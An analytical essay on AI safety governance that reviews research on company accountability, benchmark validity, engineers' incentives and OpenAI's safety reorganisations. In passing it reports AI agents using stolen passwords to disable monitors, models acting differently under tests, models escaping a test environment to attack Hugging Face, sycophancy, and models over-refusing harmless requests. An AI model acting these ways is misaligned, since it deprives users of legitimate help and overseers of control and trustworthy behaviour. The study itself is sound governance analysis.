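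Brundage also suggests that the company can look for the missing context. Suppose many requests concern vulnerabilities in one open-source library. They might come from the library's maintainers or from a government agency planning an attack. A response team can research the accounts' email addresses, or ask the authorities whether to close the accounts or keep watching them. Whether such a team exists and what it is for are facts about the company.

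His most distinctive argument is what he calls the Volkswagen problem, after the carmaker whose vehicles behaved differently during emissions tests. An evaluator can examine an AI system thoroughly without knowing whether it is the one the company uses. Finding out requires evidence about the company, such as whether managers pressed engineers to cut costs.

He is less convincing when he argues that organisations are easier to oversee because they change more slowly than their products. He observed that the leading companies had publicly revised their safety frameworks at most four times while launching many more systems. But a company's habits can change without any revision to its framework, and the weakened pledges to pause show that the frameworks are not very stable either.

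Brundage still wants outsiders to test systems, because they can't tell whether a company follows its policies without examining some of its products closely. He proposes organisational safety cases, which would combine evidence about each system with evidence about the company's security, use of computing power and the likelihood that staff would discover and correct serious violations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) similarly proposes that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

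### A borrowed conscience

Singhal, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, tries to explain why so much AI governance still focuses on the model. Safety frameworks and recent laws describe dangers in which the model undermines its safeguards, evades control or pursues its own goals, so the model seems solely responsible for its failures. But its judgement comes from the people who produced the training data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Singhal compares this to the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a speed bump, which slows drivers as an engineer intended even when the engineer is no longer there.

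On this view, a company that says its model "went rogue" is describing a gap in human foresight as the act of a machine. Singhal calls the underlying mistake the conscience fallacy, the belief that a system is safe because someone has installed a conscience in its most visible component. This belief creates false assurance, because the model cannot check what a deployer intends or what other software does with its output. It also misdirects repairs. After a failure, the developer adds a safeguard or tightens a threshold, and nobody records who made the decisions that led to the failure.

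Singhal also argues that what developers call safety is closer to security. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and society's values determine what is tolerable. In computing, security usually means enforcing a policy that the system's owner has written. A developer that sets its own danger thresholds and checks that its models stay within them is doing security work, though that work may be useful.

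Singhal's proposed remedies go well beyond the model. Incident reports should identify who made the decisions, and companies should follow a constitution of their own that outsiders can check. Singhal also wants rules on training data, and wants developers to study a system's effects gradually in limited domains before wider use. A developer that keeps its methods secret should have to show that its model did not cause a reported harm. This last proposal fits poorly with the rest of the paper, because it puts the burden on one company for outcomes that Singhal attributes to many people.

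The strongest objection, which Singhal addresses, is that safety frameworks already assess risks in deployment and assign responsibilities within the company, so they can reasonably start from what the model can do. Singhal agrees that this is a reasonable start, but sees the fallacy in ending the process with the developer choosing the risks, setting the thresholds and judging its own safeguards sufficient. Singhal accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary and leaves open how well they work.

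This is a good reply to a slightly different question. If a regulator set the thresholds and did the checking, the complaint that developers judge themselves would largely disappear, even if every safeguard were still in the model. And a developer could study each deployment in detail and still decide for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable. So Singhal shows a lack of accountability, because no outside forum makes that decision. The claim that a component can't be safe by itself needs Leveson's argument.

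### What a test of the model can settle

The dispute is easier to resolve for particular dangers than for safety in general.

| Question | Can tests of the model alone answer it? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Will it make sexual images of children? | Largely | Filters for cases that training misses |
| Can a fraudster use it to write phishing emails? | Yes, but the answer is nearly always "yes" | Account monitoring and email scanners |
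| Will an agent use a password that nobody gave it? | Partly | Network permissions, logs and someone who can stop it |
| Can a thief copy the weights? | No | The company's security |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | No | Who decides, and to whom they answer |

Narayanan and Kapoor establish that alignment can't prevent misuse that looks like ordinary work, and no later advance in training has removed that limit. O'Keefe is right that this is no reason to stop working on the model, and the coding agent is better evidence for his view than anything in the 2024 exchange. Leveson and Dobbe show why even a well-behaved agent needs people who can observe and stop it. Brundage adds that those people work for a company, so an evaluator who never looks at the company can't know whether they would do so.

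## Why does the daily work pull teams towards the model?

An engineer can accept that safety depends on the company as well as the model and still spend her whole week on the model. Several features of the work encourage this. Testing a model's behaviour produces scores, unlike setting up an escalation path. Each team owns a component, so work that falls between two teams may have no owner. Companies seem to hire and promote people mainly for their skill in machine learning. The field also first described the danger as a technical flaw in the model.

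The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Interviews with engineers directly support the explanation about component ownership. Researchers have examined the safety scores, but the claim that scores draw effort away from organisational work comes mainly from economic theory. The evidence on hiring and promotion is indirect. The evidence on the technical framing comes from what researchers have written, and the framing's effect on teams is an inference.

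### Work that produces a score

A team that changes a model can run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and compare its score with those of last month's version and competitors' models. It is much harder to tell whether an escalation path, the route a warning takes to someone who can act on it, has improved. In most weeks, a good one produces no visible results. If staff send more warnings this quarter than last, the product may have become more dangerous, or staff may have started to trust the process. A company can time how long a warning takes to arrive in a drill, but the drill won't show whether an engineer would speak up against her own manager's launch.

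Economists have a standard model of jobs like this, in which the employer can measure one part of the work but not another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced it with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests were accurate and teachers responded strongly to pay.

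A simple version with two tasks is enough to show the effect. Suppose an engineer divides her effort between improving a model's safety scores (e1) and following up warnings (e2). Her company can measure e1 but not e2. She gains b1 from each unit of effort on scores and b2 from each unit on warnings, and these gains include the satisfaction of doing the right thing as well as money and promotion. The effort costs her

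(e1² + e2² + 2g·e1·e2) / 2

where g stands for how strongly the two tasks compete for her attention. If g is zero, work on one task makes the other no harder. If g is positive, the more she does of one, the more costly the other becomes.

She adds effort to each task until the gain from a little more equals the cost of a little more, which gives two equations:

b1 = e1 + g·e2

b2 = e2 + g·e1

Solving them for the two efforts gives:

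e1 = (b1 − g·b2) / (1 − g²)

e2 = (b2 − g·b1) / (1 − g²)

The numbers in this table are illustrative and don't come from any AI company.

| Situation | b1 | b2 | g | Effort on scores (e1) | Effort on warnings (e2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscience alone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Better scores also bring promotion | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The same, but the tasks compete less | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
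| The same, but the tasks don't compete | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Both tasks bring promotion | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

When the company starts to reward scores, the engineer stops following up warnings, although she cares about them as much as before. Because she already puts 0.8 units of effort into scores, the first bit of work on warnings would add a burden of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per unit. That equals the value she places on the work, so she gains nothing by starting it. Her total effort has risen from 0.53 to 0.80, so a manager who looks at the scores, or at how hard she works, will think that things have improved. The company can't simply move to the last row, because rewarding her work on warnings would require measuring it.

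This version assumes that one person does both jobs, that rewards rise in proportion to effort, and that the prospect of promotion does not change her conscience. It also leaves out luck and the worker's dislike of risk, which Holmstrom and Milgrom include. Their model also differs slightly in that workers willingly do a certain amount without extra pay and need incentives only to go beyond it.

The most important assumption is that the tasks compete. If following up warnings helps the engineer find weaknesses in the model, g could be negative, and rewarding scores would then increase her work on warnings. That is plausible for someone on a red team, but less so for someone trying to raise a benchmark result before a deadline.

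Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a homeowner who can easily measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether he is careful and helpful. If the job is worthless without that care, the best contract in their model pays a flat fee with no bonus for speed. By the same reasoning, a company that thought warnings were essential would stop rewarding benchmark scores. This would probably be difficult, because some of the rewards, such as a researcher's reputation and job offers from other laboratories, come from outside the company.

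Their theory has some support from other industries. For example, they cite research showing that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent agents, when it was hard to measure what each person sold. The theory predicts this because independent agents usually earn commission and would neglect anything that didn't increase their sales. But this doesn't show that AI engineers neglect warnings because of benchmarks. Showing that would require records of how engineers spend their time, ideally from before and after a company changed what it rewarded.

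### What the safety scores measure

The scores may not measure safety very well either. This could pull teams further towards the model, because a company can sometimes raise a safety score just by making its model more capable, which it wants to do anyway.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined this with 26 chat models. It combined each model's results on twelve tests of general ability into a single capability score, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each of a range of safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical.

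Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated closely with general capability. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether they recognise everyday moral norms. For comparison, the average correlation between tests of general capability was about 68%. They call it "safetywashing" when someone presents improvements in capability as progress on safety.

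More capable models did worse on other benchmarks. They were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they had more knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. They also tended to be slightly less resistant to jailbreaks. So a company that reported only its TruthfulQA and ETHICS scores would have shown steady progress while some of the dangers grew.

A safety improvement can be real even when it correlates highly with capability. If a more capable model repeats fewer myths, its users are better off. Ren and colleagues accept this, and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve. They object to companies taking credit for safety work when they have only built a more capable model.

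The models in that study are now old, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) later found similar problems. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, so the more capable models did worse. The overall findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

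One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question mentions that a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. When companies release a model, BBQ is often the only bias result they report.

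Refusal is an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and benchmarks for the two kinds of refusal clearly measured different things. Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove the benchmarks are badly made, since a word like "bias" can cover several separate problems.

Tests of agents have similar weaknesses. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on one benchmark for not carrying out harmful tasks, but last on another for recognising harmless behaviour, wrongly flagging nearly all of it as harmful.

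That second benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell which records of agents' actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. This is because 52.7% of the records are unsafe and the scoring formula, F1, gives no direct credit for recognising a safe one. Wang and colleagues argue that a customer shouldn't choose a model on one such score. They expect tests of different behaviours to disagree, and they don't suggest that any developer has exploited this weakness in R-Judge.

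Most safety benchmarks also test isolated exchanges, so they can't show whether anyone reads the logs. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the benchmarks it surveyed test this way.

Ren and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks influence where researchers put their effort and funders put their money. This is likely, but they assert it without measuring it. The research on benchmarks shows that safety scores are easy to produce and easy to misread, but not what teams would have done with their time without them.

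### What lies between components

Programmers have built large systems out of separate parts, or modules, since the 1970s. Each module hides its inner workings, so people can use it without understanding them. This lets many people work at once, and teams often divide along the same lines as the code.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI at companies, in universities and on open-source projects. Nearly all accepted that AI could do harm, but they usually thought that preventing it was the job of someone else in the chain of suppliers and customers.

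Their reasons depended on where they worked in the chain. One person who made general tools compared himself to someone who sells a pipe-making machine to a customer who then makes gun barrels with it. He didn't see how he could have stopped that. Another had built a machine translation demo from existing parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the software framework, because it was open source, or for biased translations, because the client who deployed the service would have final responsibility.

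The engineers believed that people closer to the final product had more control, but those people often didn't take responsibility. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality products for the defence industry was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users. When colleagues brought him into conversations with customers, he saw this as a fault in the process.

The problems that did get attention were mainly those that the public already worried about and that an engineer could deal with inside one module, such as privacy and narrow kinds of bias. One researcher who did AI work for the military was concerned about mathematical bias in cyber weapons, but less concerned about bias in his customers' choice of targets. He worried more about the part he had built, which is probably the clearest evidence that dividing work into components favours technical fixes.

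The interviews also showed confusion about who had the right to make decisions. One engineer learned from an announcement that his company's leaders had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part in it. Another had to fill in an ethics assessment for a body scanner and was unsure whether he had the authority to answer questions about the wider product.

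Engineers did sometimes act on their concerns. One team removed parts of its software so that customers couldn't easily turn a face detection tool into one for identifying people. In another case, a client asked for a system to track garment workers. An engineer watched the client's footage of people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would report them for taking a break. Her team kept giving the project a low priority until the client went away. This may have been good for the workers, but it bypassed any escalation path. If nobody told management why the project had stalled, another team could have accepted the same job later.

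The study has clear limits as evidence here. Widder and Nafus recruited some of their 27 participants through existing contacts, and the interviews predate ChatGPT. The interviews covered responsible AI in general, not catastrophic risks or dangerous incidents. Many of the participants also supplied software to other companies, whereas a frontier laboratory does much more of the work itself.

Developers showed a similar pattern in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a study from before the current generation of models. They ultimately placed the responsibility on their users, even when they had shown a commitment to preventing harm. Several more recent works describe the same pattern, but not all of them add new evidence. For example, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) restates Widder and Nafus's findings, and Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* lists modularity among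 four common barriers based on existing literature.

Large developers divide work in a similar way within one company. Suppose one team trains a model to refuse requests for help with poisons, and another builds a filter for the same requests. Each team tolerates a few failures because it expects the other team's safeguard to catch them. Both safeguards pass their own tests, but some requests get past both, perhaps because the same unusual wording defeats them. Neither team has broken a rule, and unless somebody is responsible for testing the two safeguards together, a user will find the problem before the company does.

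This kind of risk is even harder to see when the components come from different companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a danger may come from how suppliers' technologies interact and only appear once a customer uses the product. Suppliers may also withhold what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should make just one person responsible for each task. But the employer in their model already knows what all the tasks are. A company can't assign an owner to the gap between the training and the filter if nobody has noticed it.

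The model probably gets the most effort because the other components depend on it and it has the most benchmarks. Component ownership alone doesn't explain this focus, because it could also lead a company to look after its filters and neglect everything else.

### Many hands

Dividing the work also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable after something goes wrong. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) applied the phrase to government, where so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is difficult to say which of them is morally responsible for it.

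Thompson rejected two common answers, which are to hold the person at the top responsible or to hold everybody responsible together. He thought both distorted what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether she acted of her own will. For the poison filter, this would mean asking who accepted the failures and whether they were free to delay the release.

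The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. She named many hands as one of four barriers to accountability, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). The others were:

- treating bugs as unavoidable, so that nobody has to answer for them;
- blaming the computer as if it were a moral agent;
- letting software companies own their products without being liable for them.

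*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) explains that her account of many hands distinguished several levels. A company may have no single person responsible for all the decisions about a piece of software. Separate groups within the company write different parts of it, and those parts often depend on software from elsewhere. Machine learning adds further steps. For example, developers train many versions of a model and pick the best by a measure they chose, such as average accuracy. If the model then fails badly for a small group of users, the people who chose that measure may have contributed to the failure as much as those who wrote the code.

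The problem of many hands matters for accountability in Bovens's sense because a forum needs an actor to question. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when responsibility is spread across roles, teams and levels of management, accountability can become so diluted that nobody is answerable for harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment along the whole supply chain, which poor records make worse.

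But a company can partly avoid the problem of many hands by deciding in advance who will answer for a release, even if hundreds of people worked on it. That person can then insist on knowing what each team has assumed. The difficulty is finding someone with enough authority who is willing to take on that responsibility.

### Whose skills count

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest protecting work that an employer can't measure by giving it to separate people. In their model, the employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the rest into another. Someone who only follows up warnings isn't distracted by trying to improve a benchmark score.

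AI companies partly do this by employing separate governance or incident staff. It can't solve the whole problem, because whoever notices a danger has to raise the first warning, and that person is often an engineer with scores to improve. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that the person with the measurable job should get the stronger incentives. If promotion works the same way, people who are good at raising scores will tend to become managers, and may then hire others like themselves. That last step goes beyond what they showed.

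Interviews by Widder and Nafus give some indirect support, since they show that ethics work often had low status. One participant said he had no time for responsible AI in his normal week, and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it. Teams had contractors write model cards, partly because such tasks could take surprisingly long. One woman felt that her colleagues had pigeonholed her into "release steps", the administrative work before a launch that nobody else wanted. A university researcher said conferences usually wanted his results and didn't ask what ethical steps he had taken.

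The people with the most relevant knowledge didn't always do the work. At one company, software engineers often filled in the ethics assessments. A researcher there who regularly talked to customers thought he might do it better, but it wasn't his role. In another case, a student was building software to detect cancer without knowing how the X-ray machines produced the images, so he couldn't judge the limits of his data.

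Widder and Nafus didn't examine job advertisements, promotion criteria or pay, so none of this is direct evidence about hiring or promotion. Low-status work also exists in every industry. The participants were mostly engineers with training in machine learning, so it isn't surprising that they saw other work as secondary.

Companies also have an innocent reason to hire for technical skill, since nobody can train or test a frontier model without it and people who have it are scarce. A company should keep its alignment researchers, but it could also hire a few experts on hospital safety, who might notice different things. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, mentions a study in which a sociologist was particularly valuable as a critic of safety claims. It adds that a critic needs independence, information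 and influence over decisions, since otherwise the company only appears to have examined its work.

### Danger as a flaw in the machine

People also tend to look for dangers where their field has taught them to look. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) says that researchers have typically described AI safety through sets of problematic behaviours, and cites influential papers from 2016 and 2021 as examples. If safety means that a model doesn't do certain things, the obvious way to improve safety is to change the model.

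Ren and colleagues describe two traditions in safety research. One starts from large, speculative risks and works back to problems in machine learning that researchers can study now. The other finds flaws in existing systems and patches them. Despite their many differences, both produce technical problems for machine-learning researchers to solve. Even Ren and colleagues, who criticise much of this work, define AI safety in their paper as a set of machine-learning research goals. That definition is reasonable for a paper about benchmarks, but it excludes organisational improvements such as a better escalation path.

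Kroll and colleagues blame the technical framing partly on a belief that AI is completely new and older ideas about safety don't apply to it. Someone who believes this has little reason to study how airlines or nuclear plants handle warnings. Kroll and colleagues quote Ahmed and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that the community concerned with existential risk from AI had "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions".

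One of their examples shows what the framing can miss. An American healthcare model helped decide which patients should receive extra care, using the cost of their treatment as a measure of how ill they were. But Black patients spent far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias, but they chose the wrong thing to predict. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would have underestimated Black patients' needs.

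Kroll and colleagues go too far when they reject questions about risk "from AI" itself. A coding agent that uses a stolen password to switch off its monitor is partly a technical problem, and the people who studied such behaviour early were right to do so. Kroll and colleagues drew their evidence from published research and past disasters and didn't observe AI teams, so they can't show that reading different papers would have changed how an engineer spent her time.

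People may also keep treating safety as a property of models because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *AI safety is not a model property*. A company could find out with confidence whether a model was safe to release, and researchers could apply the technical methods they already have. Responsibility would be simple too, because a company would be liable if and only if its safety guarantee failed.

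They argue this without data, but it would explain why the framing has survived so much criticism. It would also mean that the framing comes partly from companies' interests, which would make it hard to separate from commercial pressure.

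## What do deadlines, money and power inside the company add?

Engineers rarely decide how much their company spends on safety or who may stop a release. Executives decide both, and they have their own reason to prefer model safeguards, which don't restrict them. They would have to pay for an accountability structure and then accept its decisions.

### Why an executive might prefer a filter to a veto

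Suppose a chief executive is considering two proposals. One is a filter that stops the company's chatbot from explaining how to make poisons. The other gives the head of safety the right to block any release. The filter helps her whenever it prevents an answer that would have hurt someone and embarrassed the company. The right to block a release changes the outcome only when she wants to release a product and the head of safety doesn't, and then it overrules her. If she trusts her own judgement, she will prefer to hear the advice and keep the decision.

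She might still accept the veto if she expects a rival's launch to tempt her to hurry and wants someone to stop her. She may also need to persuade customers, staff or a regulator that she will keep a promise, and they have more reason to believe her if she can't break it alone. Anthropic, for example, requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve certain risky decisions. Model safeguards also have drawbacks for executives, since filters turn away honest customers and alignment research uses computing power that could train the next product.

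If the argument is right, companies should readily fix faults in a product but resist complaints about its purpose. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) found roughly this pattern in *It's about power*. In the summer of 2022, they received 115 responses to a survey that asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they worked on, and what happened next. They also interviewed 21 of the respondents. Some concerns were about a bug, others about a deliberate feature, a whole product or the company's reason for existing. The more a concern called the company's aims into question, the harder it was to resolve.

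One engineer experienced both reactions. When he reported a fault in simulations of construction cranes, a big investigation traced it to a data entry error. On another job, a client wanted software that rounded down the GPS coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people flood insurance. He suggested adding a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary. The client said she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him. The suggestion doesn't sound difficult to program, so the technical work probably wasn't the obstacle. But several well-publicised crane accidents had already made people nervous, and fear of another may explain the better reception of his crane report as much as the type of concern does.

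Another engineer worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender. He objected to payday lending but not to his own task, and he saw no point in raising the objection because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

These engineers volunteered because they had concerns, so their answers can't show how common such experiences are. Most of their examples concern military work, privacy, advertising or surveillance rather than frontier models. The study supports the claim that managers resist objections to their aims, but supports the claim about vetoes and escalation paths only by analogy.

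*Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), an essay on the programmers' website Stack Overflow, reports that in its author's experience, ethics reviews often begin long after a senior manager has agreed to build a system for a particular client. The reviewers can improve how engineers build the system, but they often lack the power to refuse the client.

### Launch dates

Ali, Christin and colleagues studied what happens to such reviewers inside technology companies in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI, and spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

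Their interviewees mostly found colleagues friendly and willing to help until a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and the budget, and senior leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the team if it got in the way of a launch. One director they interviewed said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

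The burden of proof also fell on whoever wanted to slow down. An intern at a company that made money from user engagement had to look for evidence that it would lose more by leaving its platform alone than by limiting it. He never saw anyone find such evidence, and without it the company carried on. Managers left safety work unrewarded because it was hard to measure, which is the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but they also treated the lack of a measurement as a reason to go ahead.

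Pay and promotion add to the pressure to deliver. In interviews and a survey for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), product managers described incentives tied to efficiency and delivery, with no matching reward for ethical oversight. One said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff".

The pressure also exists outside American companies. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, testing firms, government projects and universities. Red teaming usually began after the software was finished, and sometimes just before its release. One tester's boss hinted that the "blue team", the staff who defend the system, ought to win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team got into a weather prediction system through a back door and paused the sensors connected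 to its AI. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop, even though the defenders had no way to repair the flaw.

Late testing affects which fix a company chooses. Suppose testers find a serious weakness two weeks before a launch. A filter might take three days, retraining the model might take a month, and nobody knows how long it would take to decide whether the company should sell the product at all. A manager who has to meet the launch date will choose the filter, even if she agrees that the question of whether to sell the product is more important.

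When a company delays a model, it alone loses customers to competitors, while many of the people the delay protects are not its customers. Ren, Cheon and Li report that smaller companies and late entrants often gave red teaming a low priority so that they could compete. An engineer at an e-commerce company told them that the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, since regulators would notice only the worst. That is one engineer's account, but it shows how a company can lower its standards as its rivals lower theirs without becoming the least compliant.

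Release dates at the frontier have also moved closer together. Zeff (2026), in WIRED's *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly". This doesn't prove that OpenAI tests each model less. Automated tests can run faster, and a model that differs little from the last one may need fewer new tests. But some steps are harder to shorten, because outside experts need time to attack a model and executives need time to read the results and change their minds.

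### Who takes the risk of objecting

If a company has no clear procedure for stopping a product, someone has to object in person. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, 21 of them in the United States. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and eleven did so in time they volunteered outside their official jobs. Their employers usually acted only under outside pressure, most often from bad publicity, so some staff asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Several said people listened to their concerns because they were senior, an advantage junior engineers don't have.

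Rakova and colleagues then gave 13 small groups at a machine-learning conference a fictional company with the same problems. Several groups recommended giving the power to veto an AI system to people at many levels, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees, investors and board members. Under this proposal, nobody could overrule a veto for other reasons. Executives have more reason to resist this than almost any other safety measure, and the groups didn't have to run the company. The recommendation also doesn't address the risk that, if many people hold an absolute veto, one mistaken person can stop a useful product.

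Objecting can harm the person who does it. One of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had started his company's work on AI ethics. He left because he expected to find a problem just before or after a launch and have no protection if he spoke up. Engineers told Widder and colleagues that savings made it easier to object and dependants made it harder. A worker whose visa depends on the job may, after losing it, have to find another job quickly or leave the country. Some objections succeeded. One developer told his manager to fire him if necessary, because he would not put patients at risk with a rushed update to hospital software. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update.

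A larger survey suggests that open refusal is unusual. Researchers in Oslo surveyed 421 software developers in 2024, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Almost three-quarters said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, and more than half had regretted the social effects of a project at their current company. However, answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to behaviour at work, and some restrictions on freedom are reasonable security measures.

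### What has changed since 2022

Rakova and colleagues, Ali and colleagues, and Widder and colleagues collected their evidence between 2019 and 2022, before most companies had large generative AI products. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work in industry, published up to August 2025. More than 120 of them mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development, which confirms the main complaint in the earlier research. Staff still work to timetables and budgets set by model developers or product teams, and some say they have time only for superficial checks. Startups find it harder than large companies to support this work.

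The review also covers studies since 2023, which describe more specialised jobs, established procedures for testing fairness, and companies that count good documentation towards some employees' performance targets. The 2019 picture of lone volunteers is therefore out of date for large companies. But the tools these specialists use focus on a model's outputs and offer less help with earlier choices, such as which problem to solve or which data to use. A company can thus hire more people for responsible AI and still have most of them work on the model.

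The count of 120 studies measures how often researchers came across the complaint, not how serious it was. Many of the studies also concern fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions, and few offer much evidence about catastrophic risks at a frontier laboratory. Deng and colleagues also found that staff often won their leaders' support by pointing to existing or expected regulation. This fits the argument about executives, who have less reason to resist a restriction if the law would impose it anyway.

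### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI is worth examining in detail because it has reorganised its safety staff so often. It aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

| Date | Team | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Research on controlling AI far more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it after both leaders left |
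| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Preparing for the safe development and use of AGI | Its leader resigned and its staff joined other teams |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Its seven members joined other teams |
| July 2026 | Safety teams in general | Safeguards, testing and alignment | They began to report to a vice-president of research and safety |
| Late July 2026 | Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them | The *Financial Times* reported its end, which OpenAI denies |

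The Superalignment team fits the argument about executives badly, because it did technical research on models and had no veto over releases. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, *Fortune* reported that the team never received the 20% of the company's computing power that OpenAI had promised it. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote as he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". If he was right, commercial pressure at OpenAI also hurt model-level work that wouldn't help the next product.

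*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people at the company had worked on AGI safety and about 16 remained in August 2024. Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI and a critic of the company, had left that April. His figure excluded people who worked on the safety of existing models, and he said some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

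Money affected what people could say after they left. The day after Leike left, news broke that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a lifetime agreement not to criticise it and losing equity they had already earned. Obsolete reports that this equity was most of the pay for many of them.

Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, later argued for assessing whole companies and not only their models. In his farewell message, he told colleagues that they had an obligation to raise concerns and that people almost always overestimate the risk of doing so. But he was a senior adviser with six years at the company, so speaking up may have been less risky for him than for others. He left partly to publish more freely. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI, and warned of a gap between companies' interests and society's that regulation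 could help reduce.

The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team probably matters least. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a team created to promote OpenAI's mission, and a TechCrunch article quoted by Ftrain says the team communicated that mission to the public and to staff. Its closure is therefore weak evidence of how well OpenAI can test or stop a model, although Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* treats the team as a likely successor to Superalignment.

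The changes of July 2026 matter more. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Jain reports to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, who reports to Chen. A warning from Jain's staff therefore passes through the head of research, who is also responsible for model training.

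Later that summer, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), from the technology site TNW, repeated the *Financial Times*' report about Preparedness. OpenAI reportedly disbanded the team weeks after its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team, but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. OpenAI also said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

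In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of separate kinds of risk. The accounts differ mainly on whether these people still form a team. For safety, it matters more whether someone considers all the risks together and can delay a release. According to OpenAI, Jain considers the risks together, but her title doesn't show whether she can delay a release.

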